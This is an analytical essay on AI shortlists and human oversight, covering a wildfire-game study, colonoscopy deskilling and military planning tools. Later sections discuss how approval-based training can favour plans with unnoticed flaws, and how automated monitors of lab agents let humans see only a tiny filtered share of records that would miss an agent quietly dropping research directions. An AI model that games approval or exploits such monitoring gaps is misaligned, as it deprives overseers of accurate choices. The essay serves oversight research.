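Picking a diagnosis from a list is a single decision that is right or wrong, but fighting a fire takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the choices that follow. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested an enforced shortlist on decisions of this second kind in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. In their study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a forest fire game in which an AI decided at every turn where the players could use water.

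### How the game and the list work

The forest is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. Each turn, the player picks one burning tile and puts out the fire there, which leaves that tile burnt. Each tile still burning may then ignite its healthy neighbours, with a chance of between 10% and 90% for each neighbour, depending on how many trees it has. If that chance is 50% and the healthy tile has two burning neighbours, it catches fire 75% of the time. A tile left burning burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

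The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. For each burning tile, it estimates how the rest of the game will go if the player puts out that tile now. The system rescales these estimates so that the worst move scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then allows every move whose score is within ε of the best and greys out the others.

Suppose four tiles are burning, and the AI predicts that the fire will burn 20 more tiles if the player puts out A, 20.5 for B, 24 for C and 30 for D. The scores are 1 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.6 for C and 0 for D. With ε = 0.1, the player may choose A or B. Raising ε to 0.5 adds C, and ε = 1 allows all four. With ε = 0, she can usually choose only the AI's top-ranked tile.

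The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the top one, so a move just below the cutoff is sometimes allowed. This makes the players' average results change smoothly as ε changes, which helps the designers search for the best setting.

### Best results with few moves open

The researchers tried about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each. People did best when ε was between 0.08 and 0.12, which limited them to moves the AI rated nearly as high as its top-rated move. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help, and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone.

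The reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so these percentages are best read as reductions in damage. For example, if people alone lost 50 tiles per game, the AI alone would lose about 36, and people choosing from its lists about 35. Nearly all the improvement over unaided play comes from the AI. Since a game has 100 tiles, the people can't have saved more than about two tiles per game on average compared with the AI alone.

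The researchers argue that their method can't do worse on average than the person or the AI alone. Setting ε to 1 lets the person play freely, setting it to 0 in effect leaves the game to the AI, and the designer picks the value that works best. This is a good argument for the average player, but every player gets the same ε, and one who is better than the AI would do better with more moves open. The system also uses the same ε at every stage of the fire, which the researchers think could be improved.

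The study didn't include players who saw the AI's recommendations and were free to ignore them, so it shows that people do better with an enforced list than with no help, but not that enforcing the list was necessary. The photograph experiment did compare enforced and open lists.

### What the person can still add

The system's mathematical model allows the person to know more than the AI. Straitouri and colleagues give as examples a doctor who has talked to the patient and an officer who knows which resources are short during a disaster. But in the game, the AI received the same information as the players, so their small gain over the AI must have come from choosing better among moves that the AI rated almost equally.

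People might contribute more in a real fire than in the game, but a short list can stop them from using what they know. Suppose a commander hears by radio that a family is trapped near tile D. The AI doesn't have this information, so it rates D by its trees and greys it out. The commander's knowledge is most valuable when it favours a move that the AI rates badly, and a small ε removes those moves first. If designers tune ε on ordinary fires, where such news is rare, they will keep it small.

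A doctor given a list of three diagnoses can't tell from it what is missing, but the game's players can see every burning tile, including those they may not choose. They can notice an omission, though they can't correct it. The researchers recorded the state of the forest, the chosen move and the reward at each turn, but not whether the player wanted a forbidden tile. Recording clicks on greyed-out tiles would be an easy way to find out where people disagree with the AI.

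### Nothing limits how often the best move is missing

Unlike conformal prediction, the wildfire system doesn't let the designer set a miss rate, because ε measures a distance between the AI's scores. If the AI badly underrates the best move, the list omits that move, and the method doesn't limit how often this happens.

The search for the best ε also relies only on average reward and doesn't check for omissions. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, has people play at the midpoint of each half and compares their average rewards. It drops any part of the range that does clearly worse than the best, halves what remains and repeats. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the result gets closer to the best possible average as people play more games. But the search treats two settings with the same average as equally good, even if one loses a few extra tiles in most games and the other occasionally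 forbids the move that would have saved the forest.

Conventional calibration of the shortlist would need past cases in which the best move is known. After a real fire, nobody knows what the best move was, because the commander sees only what followed from the moves she made. In a simulator, a designer could replay each position hundreds of times with every possible move, find the best one, and count how often the shortlist includes it. This would estimate the shortlist's coverage, but only for fires that behave like the simulated ones.

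Without such an estimate, the designer can't state a miss rate, which makes it harder to decide who should answer for a bad outcome. After a fire, the commander could say that the system had forbidden the right move, the designer could reply that the setting gave the best results on average, and both could be right.

The researchers tested only one task, which they call a toy game, and acknowledge that it may not represent real decisions. They leave safety and fairness in high-stakes uses to later work. The study cost £5,280, and they expect similar studies of real tasks to be expensive.

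### Which errors remain as the AI improves

An AI that hides the best move less often would weaken the objection to enforced lists, but by how much depends on what the designer does with the improvement. The calculation is easiest for tasks with one right answer, where accuracy is c × p, as in the clinic example. The share of errors that the person can't correct is

(1 − c) ÷ (1 − c × p).

The table applies this to invented figures.

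| Coverage c | Accuracy when the right answer is listed, p | Errors per 100 | Out-of-list errors | Share out of the person's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 14.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.95 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 2% |

Every later row has fewer errors than the first, so better AI helps in all of them. The share out of reach depends on which factor improves faster. It barely changes when both kinds of error fall tenfold, from the first row to the fourth.

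A designer who keeps the miss rate at 5% while the AI improves will end up near the second row. The lists become shorter because the AI is more certain, and people rarely choose wrongly from a list of one or two. Nearly all the remaining errors are then omissions. To reach the last row, the designer would have to use the better AI to raise coverage instead of to shorten the lists.

The last row has far fewer out-of-list errors than the third (0.1 against 1), but more errors overall (5.1 against 2.0). If a second reviewer checks every decision and never changes a right one to a wrong one, she has to catch more than about 78% of the in-list errors for the last row to end up with fewer errors than the third. A designer without such a reviewer would do better with the third row, even though half of its errors are out-of-list and can't be corrected.

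Tuning ε for average reward would probably shrink the shortlist as the AI improves, as a fixed miss rate does. The better the AI's first choice, the less a player can gain from the alternatives, so the best ε would fall towards zero and leave the player with one permitted move.

### Whether people keep the skill to work without the AI

Letting a person choose an answer that isn't on the AI's list helps only if she can think of one. She also needs to be able to do the work unaided for switching the system off to help. Both safeguards weaken if she loses those skills by relying on the AI.

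The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and it was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

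In the three months before the AI arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the rate before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance.

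Anyone who compared only the days with and without the AI would conclude that it raised detection by three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit in the same way, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already been using it.

The study has several weaknesses, some of which its authors point out. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years'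 experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

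A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
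|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the AI, but neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from the rate before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once people work unaided again. That would fit Osmani's suggestion that the Polish doctors had changed their habits.

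The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, which doctors may be most likely to miss when they pay less attention. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase nearly two years after their first recorded colonoscopy, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

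Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but three years of practice could have hidden a decline there too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

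Other work offers suggestive evidence. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without one averaged 67%. The trial measured how much the engineers learned from the task, not whether they forgot skills they already had.

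None of these studies tested a shortlist. The colonoscopy AI marked places on a screen, and the doctor could still find growths it missed. A person who must choose from a list may lose more skill, because she practises comparing answers but never has to come up with one.

Having doctors diagnose some of a hospital's cases without the list would give them some practice as well as audit the program. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused that fall, an audit of 5% of patients is unlikely to preserve doctors' skills.

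If doctors lost skill, a shortlist would also look safer than it is. The limit on counterfactual harm counts an omission only when the doctor would have got the case right alone, which was true of two patients in 100 in the clinic example. If years of choosing from lists leave her able to diagnose only one of those two, the measured harm falls from 2% to 1% although no patient is better off. A designer who recalibrated on her new answers could then shorten the lists and still meet the limit. To prevent this, the hospital would have to record how well its doctors did before they had the lists and measure harm against that.

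## AI agents that choose which plans their overseers see

Doctors, fingerprint examiners and players of the wildfire game chose from a fixed set of possible answers, even if the list showed them only a few. AI agents also offer people choices that have no fixed set of answers, such as plans for a piece of software, directions for a research project or ways to attack a target. Suppose a hospital asks an agent how to shorten waits in its emergency department. The agent considers hundreds of ideas and suggests three to the manager, which are to hire more nurses, open a separate clinic for minor injuries, or change the order in which staff see patients. Sending ward patients home earlier in the day would help most, because it would free beds for people waiting in the emergency department. The manager won't know that this option is missing unless she thinks of it herself.

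### No right answer to calibrate on

The hospital's question has no single right answer. Several plans might work, some better than others, and the manager learns only how the plan she picked turned out, as a commander does after a real fire. Designers therefore have no calibration data and can't guarantee a miss rate.

The number of possible plans is also unlimited, so nobody can list every way to run an emergency department and check which ones the agent left out. By contrast, a doctor who suspects an omission can look through a textbook of diseases, and the wildfire players could see every burning tile.

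In-list and out-of-list errors become matters of degree. Suppose the best possible plan would save patients 100 hours of waiting a day, the best plan on the list would save 70, and the plan the manager picks saves 50. She loses 20 hours by choosing badly from the list and 30 because the list left out the best plan. An open list might let her recover some of those 30 hours, but nobody can measure that loss because nobody knows that 100 was possible.

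The agent may have written the ward plan and discarded it. If the hospital keeps discarded plans, people can read a random sample, as lawyers do with documents, but the sample can't include a plan the agent never wrote.

### The best-looking plan out of many

A wide search for the best plan also tends to make the overseer overestimate the plan it finds. Some estimates of an option's value are too high and others too low. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated, so on average it turns out worse than estimated (Smith and Winkler 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets an option worth zero.

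In practice some plans are better than others. Suppose the true values of the hospital's plans average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's judging errors are independent of them and have the same average and standard deviation. A plan's score, or how good it looks to the manager, is its true value plus the error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If values and errors both follow the bell curve, the highest of 10 scores averages about 2.2 (1.54 standard deviations × 1.41). The highest of 1,000 averages about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41). Because values and errors vary equally, the highest score is on average split evenly between true value and error.

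| Plans the AI compares | How good the best-looking one looks | How good it is | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The wider search is worthwhile here because the plan chosen from 1,000 is twice as good as the one chosen from 10, but the overestimate also doubles. A manager who believes the estimate of 4.6 may cancel another project to pay for the plan, or skip a trial she would otherwise have run.

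The overestimate shrinks when one option is far better than the others, because that option is then chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some wrong simulation figures in the original paper, but this pattern remained.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose "disciplined skepticism", which means using Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with what was already known about such options. In the hospital example, this adjustment halves every score. A plan that looks worth 4.6 is worth 2.3 on average whether the agent compared ten plans or 1,000, so the manager doesn't need to know how many it discarded.

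The adjustment can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose plan X looks worth 3 and has the usual judging error, while plan Y looks worth 4 but is so unfamiliar that its judging error has a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted values are 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for X and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 for Y, so the manager should prefer X.

To adjust correctly, she has to know how large the errors usually are. The hospital can learn this by recording how valuable each approved plan looked and comparing that with the result. If its plans usually turn out half as valuable as they looked, halving a new plan's apparent value is about right. This comparison measures overestimates but doesn't detect better plans that the list left out.

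### Rare flaws and plans that win approval

Halving works because very large errors almost never happen under the bell curve. Suppose instead that one plan in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes it look 10 points better than it is. For example, a staffing plan might count the same nurses on two wards.

A set of ten plans includes a flawed one about 10% of the time, and the plan that looks best is worth 1.0 on average. Among 1,000 plans, about ten are flawed, and one of those nearly always looks best. It looks worth about 12 but is worth 1.1, so comparing 100 times as many plans gains almost nothing. Comparing 100 plans gives a worse result than either, about 0.8, because the set often includes exactly one flawed plan, which looks best regardless of its actual value.

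In this example, a plan that looks worth 12 is worth less on average than one that looks worth 4.6. A manager who knew about the flaw could reject any plan that looked implausibly good. But if the flaw added only three points, flawed plans would rank first in many searches without looking suspicious.

Errors are heavy-tailed when huge ones are uncommon but far more likely than under a bell curve. If errors in judging plans have heavy enough tails and the plans' true values don't, the top-scoring plan from a very wide search is hardly better on average than one picked at random, because its score is almost entirely error.

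If developers train an agent on whether people approve its plans, training reinforces anything that raises approval, such as writing a reassuring summary or leaving out a drawback. Flaws that people don't notice then become more common than they would be by chance, even if nobody intended to deceive.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, have extended this argument to an extreme case, a search through every possible future for the one a person would like best. A few of those futures look wonderful but are terrible. Someone who compares ten futures will almost certainly not come across one of these, but an exhaustive search will find them and may rank them first. The argument favours limited searches that stop once they find a good enough plan.

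Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good enough and one in a million is a disaster that looks better than any good plan. A search through 10,000 plans almost certainly includes a good one and has only a 1% chance of including a disaster. A search through ten million almost certainly includes a disaster. Limiting the search helps only if good plans are much more common than such disasters, which is an unproven assumption.

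The result also depends on whose errors affect the selection. If the agent ranks plans by its own estimates and the manager then makes her own estimate of the top plan, with errors unrelated to the agent's, her estimate averages 2.3, which is correct. If the agent ranks plans by how likely she is to approve them, it selects the plans that she overestimates, and she will overestimate them again when she checks them.

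### What people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives these figures, suggests that many users click through the permission requests by reflex, though it says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the 3% of requests that users refused were the ones they should have refused. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

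A permission request works like a shortlist with one item. The user can refuse the action, but she can't see from the request what else the agent could have done. The 39% figure is more encouraging, because an overseer whose list contains no good plan must be willing to reject the whole list. But users may reject a plan because they found a mistake, because they wanted something else from the start or because they changed their minds. The figure also leaves out plans they approved when the agent could have offered a better one.

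People who use coding agents often know what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that in a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A user who brings her own goal can check the agent's plan against it, but she has less to check the plan against if the agent also proposes the goal.

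### Research that an AI leads

AI companies already delegate some of these choices in their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research and development AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

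The 26% figure doesn't indicate whether a supervisor at AL4 sees every approach Claude considered or only the finished result. It is also rough, because Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

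Anthropic's monitoring of these agents also produces a shortlist. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and according to Mint an automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. A second system reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records in 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. Through this route, people therefore see about one record in every one or two million, and software chooses which. Reading a random sample of the rest would help show what the filter misses, but 1,000 records a week would be 20 times as many as people receive now.

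This monitoring looks for misbehaviour. An agent that drops a promising research direction has done nothing that would trigger it.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's second-hand summary, METR concluded that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them.

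Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, likewise says that people still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. It also reports a test of research judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

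The judge knew what had followed from the researcher's step, but nobody had tried the model's, so Anthropic has no right answer to compare the two steps with. Still, the model did best where people had gone wrong and badly where they had not. If only the model had written the list of next steps, it might often have left out the researcher's better one.

The same essay reports that staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. It would be convenient to let an AI decide which ones get attention by ranking them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of whether human oversight can keep pace as AI takes over more research. A company could also record how many directions an agent considered and how many of them a person saw.

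Selection by agents can work well when a project has a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored progress between a known floor and a known ceiling. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but some decline is to be expected when agents pick the method that scores highest on one test.

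### Battle plans in seconds

Military staffs draw up several possible plans, called courses of action, and a commander picks one. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for this in a series of experiments called DASH. The task in the second experiment was to choose which aircraft and weapons to use against a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

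The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, although developers had only two weeks to build it. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

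That is about 300 solutions per problem. If 30% of them were invalid, as with the algorithm that needed the change, 90 of the 300 would fail. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours, so software would have to choose which ones she sees. If its scores ignored the weather, plans that use infrared weapons could rank near the top on a cloudy day. A larger pool of plans would make it more likely that a plan with this flaw ranks first.

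The third experiment used harder problems, including how to protect a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were workable. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were workable.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reorganised that material so that its software could read it. The officer in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

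The 97% also comes from the best of seven teams' tools, which the Air Force identified after seeing the results. Picking the best result overstates how good the winner is, for the same reason that picking the best-looking plan does. The published accounts give no figure for the other six tools. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but the gap compares the best tool's result with the performance of people in general.

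The share of workable plans on a shortlist is similar to precision in document review. It doesn't measure whether a much better plan was left out, so a tool could score 100% by listing ten workable versions of the same air strike.

An Army example points the other way. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took language models trained on military doctrine into a realistic two-sided exercise. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, kept the models from writing courses of action because he thought they understood three-dimensional space poorly. His staff wrote the plans and used AI to analyse the mission and draft orders. The brigade could send out its first warning order in under half an hour and had more time to rehearse. This is one commander's account, with no comparison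 brigade, and his models differed from the purpose-built tools in the Air Force tests.

### More options, or more of the same

People consider few options by themselves, so an overseer may still have more plans to choose from with an AI's shortlist than without it. If every plan is equally good on average, the table of best-looking plans gives a value of 0.6 for the best-looking of three and 1.1 for the best-looking of ten. So an officer who would have written three plans gains from seeing an AI's ten, even though she can't be sure that the best one is among them.

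The gain depends on how much the ten plans differ. If all ten are versions of the same air strike, they have much the same merits and hidden problems, and the officer has in effect seen one plan. A count such as 6,000 solutions doesn't measure how different the plans are. She might learn more from three plans that rely on different means, such as an air strike, a cyber attack and a blockade, than from the ten that score highest.

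The effect of a shortlist also depends on whether officers still come up with their own plans. An officer who sees ten AI plans in eight seconds may never write the three she would have written herself, one of which the AI might have missed. A fair test would compare the AI's list with a list that people and the AI produced together. The Air Force accounts compare the speed and quality of the plans but don't report whether people had ideas that the tools missed.

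### A second system with different errors

An organisation could have a second AI, built by different people from different data, propose rival plans or score the first system's plans. The benefit depends on how much its errors differ from the first system's. In the hospital example, the agent could choose among the 1,000 plans using the average of two scores, each with the usual judging error.

| Score used to choose among 1,000 plans | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
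|---|---|---|
| One system | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of two systems with similar errors (correlation 0.8) | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Average of two systems with independent errors | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Two independent systems choose a better plan than one does and overestimate it by 1.3 instead of 2.3, but two similar systems do little better than one. Language models trained on much of the same text may well be similar, even if competing companies built them.

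The manager can also use the second system to check the first instead of replacing it. If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system's rating of the first's winner will average 2.3. The gap between that and the first system's score of 4.6 is a sign that the first score is too high. This check won't reveal a hidden flaw that both systems miss.

The Air Force has the means to test whether AI tools leave out workable plans. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run in one testing environment, with the stated purpose of avoiding dependence on one supplier. Giving two tools the same problem and counting the workable plans that only one of them found would be a small addition. The count would give only a minimum for what each tool omits, because it would not include plans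 that both missed.

### Drafting first, and sending the whole list back

An overseer who writes down her own options before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Results from Anthropic's research sessions suggest how much this could matter. If half of a researcher's choices were strong and half were not, the model's next step would be better than hers in about 42% of cases (the average of 20% and 64%). If she wrote her own step first and could recognise the better of the two, she would benefit in those cases and lose nothing in the rest. If she had to take the model's step, she would be no better off, and often worse off, in the other 58%. She won't always recognise the better step, so the real benefit would be smaller.

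Drafting a set of plans took 16 to 19 minutes in the Air Force experiments, which is too long for an urgent decision. One answer is the brigade's division of labour, in which AI saved time on the paperwork and the staff wrote the plans. Drafting also keeps people in practice, and their skills may fade when an AI does the work. For small decisions, an overseer could spend two minutes writing down the one option she would try herself, so that she would still notice if the list contained nothing like it.

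She can also refuse every plan and ask for more, as Claude Code users do with 39% of plans. But repeated refusals also select for plans that look better than they are. In the hospital example, a manager who sends plans back until one looks worth at least 3 will, on average, see about 59 plans and accept one that looks worth about 3.5 but is worth 1.75. If she explains each refusal, the agent can write the next plan to meet her objections, which removes only the faults she notices. A colleague who has seen none of the earlier versions would be a better judge of the final one.

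As with a list of diagnoses, the manager can answer for her choice among the plans. The hospital can answer for what the list left out, because it decided how the agent scores plans and how many it shows. To make that possible, the record of each decision should include how many plans the agent wrote, the score it used to rank them and the manager's own draft.

Organisations can also test their overseers by deliberately leaving good plans off the AI's list. An air force could take an old exercise for which experienced planners had agreed on a clearly superior plan, remove that plan and any similar ones from the list, and give the list to officers who don't know the exercise. Some officers would see only the list, some would draft their own plans first, and some would also receive a second system's proposals. The share of each group that proposed the missing plan, or at least refused the list,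 would measure how often each remedy catches an omission. The test works only for problems that already have a known solution, so it can't cover unsolved problems, where omissions may matter most.
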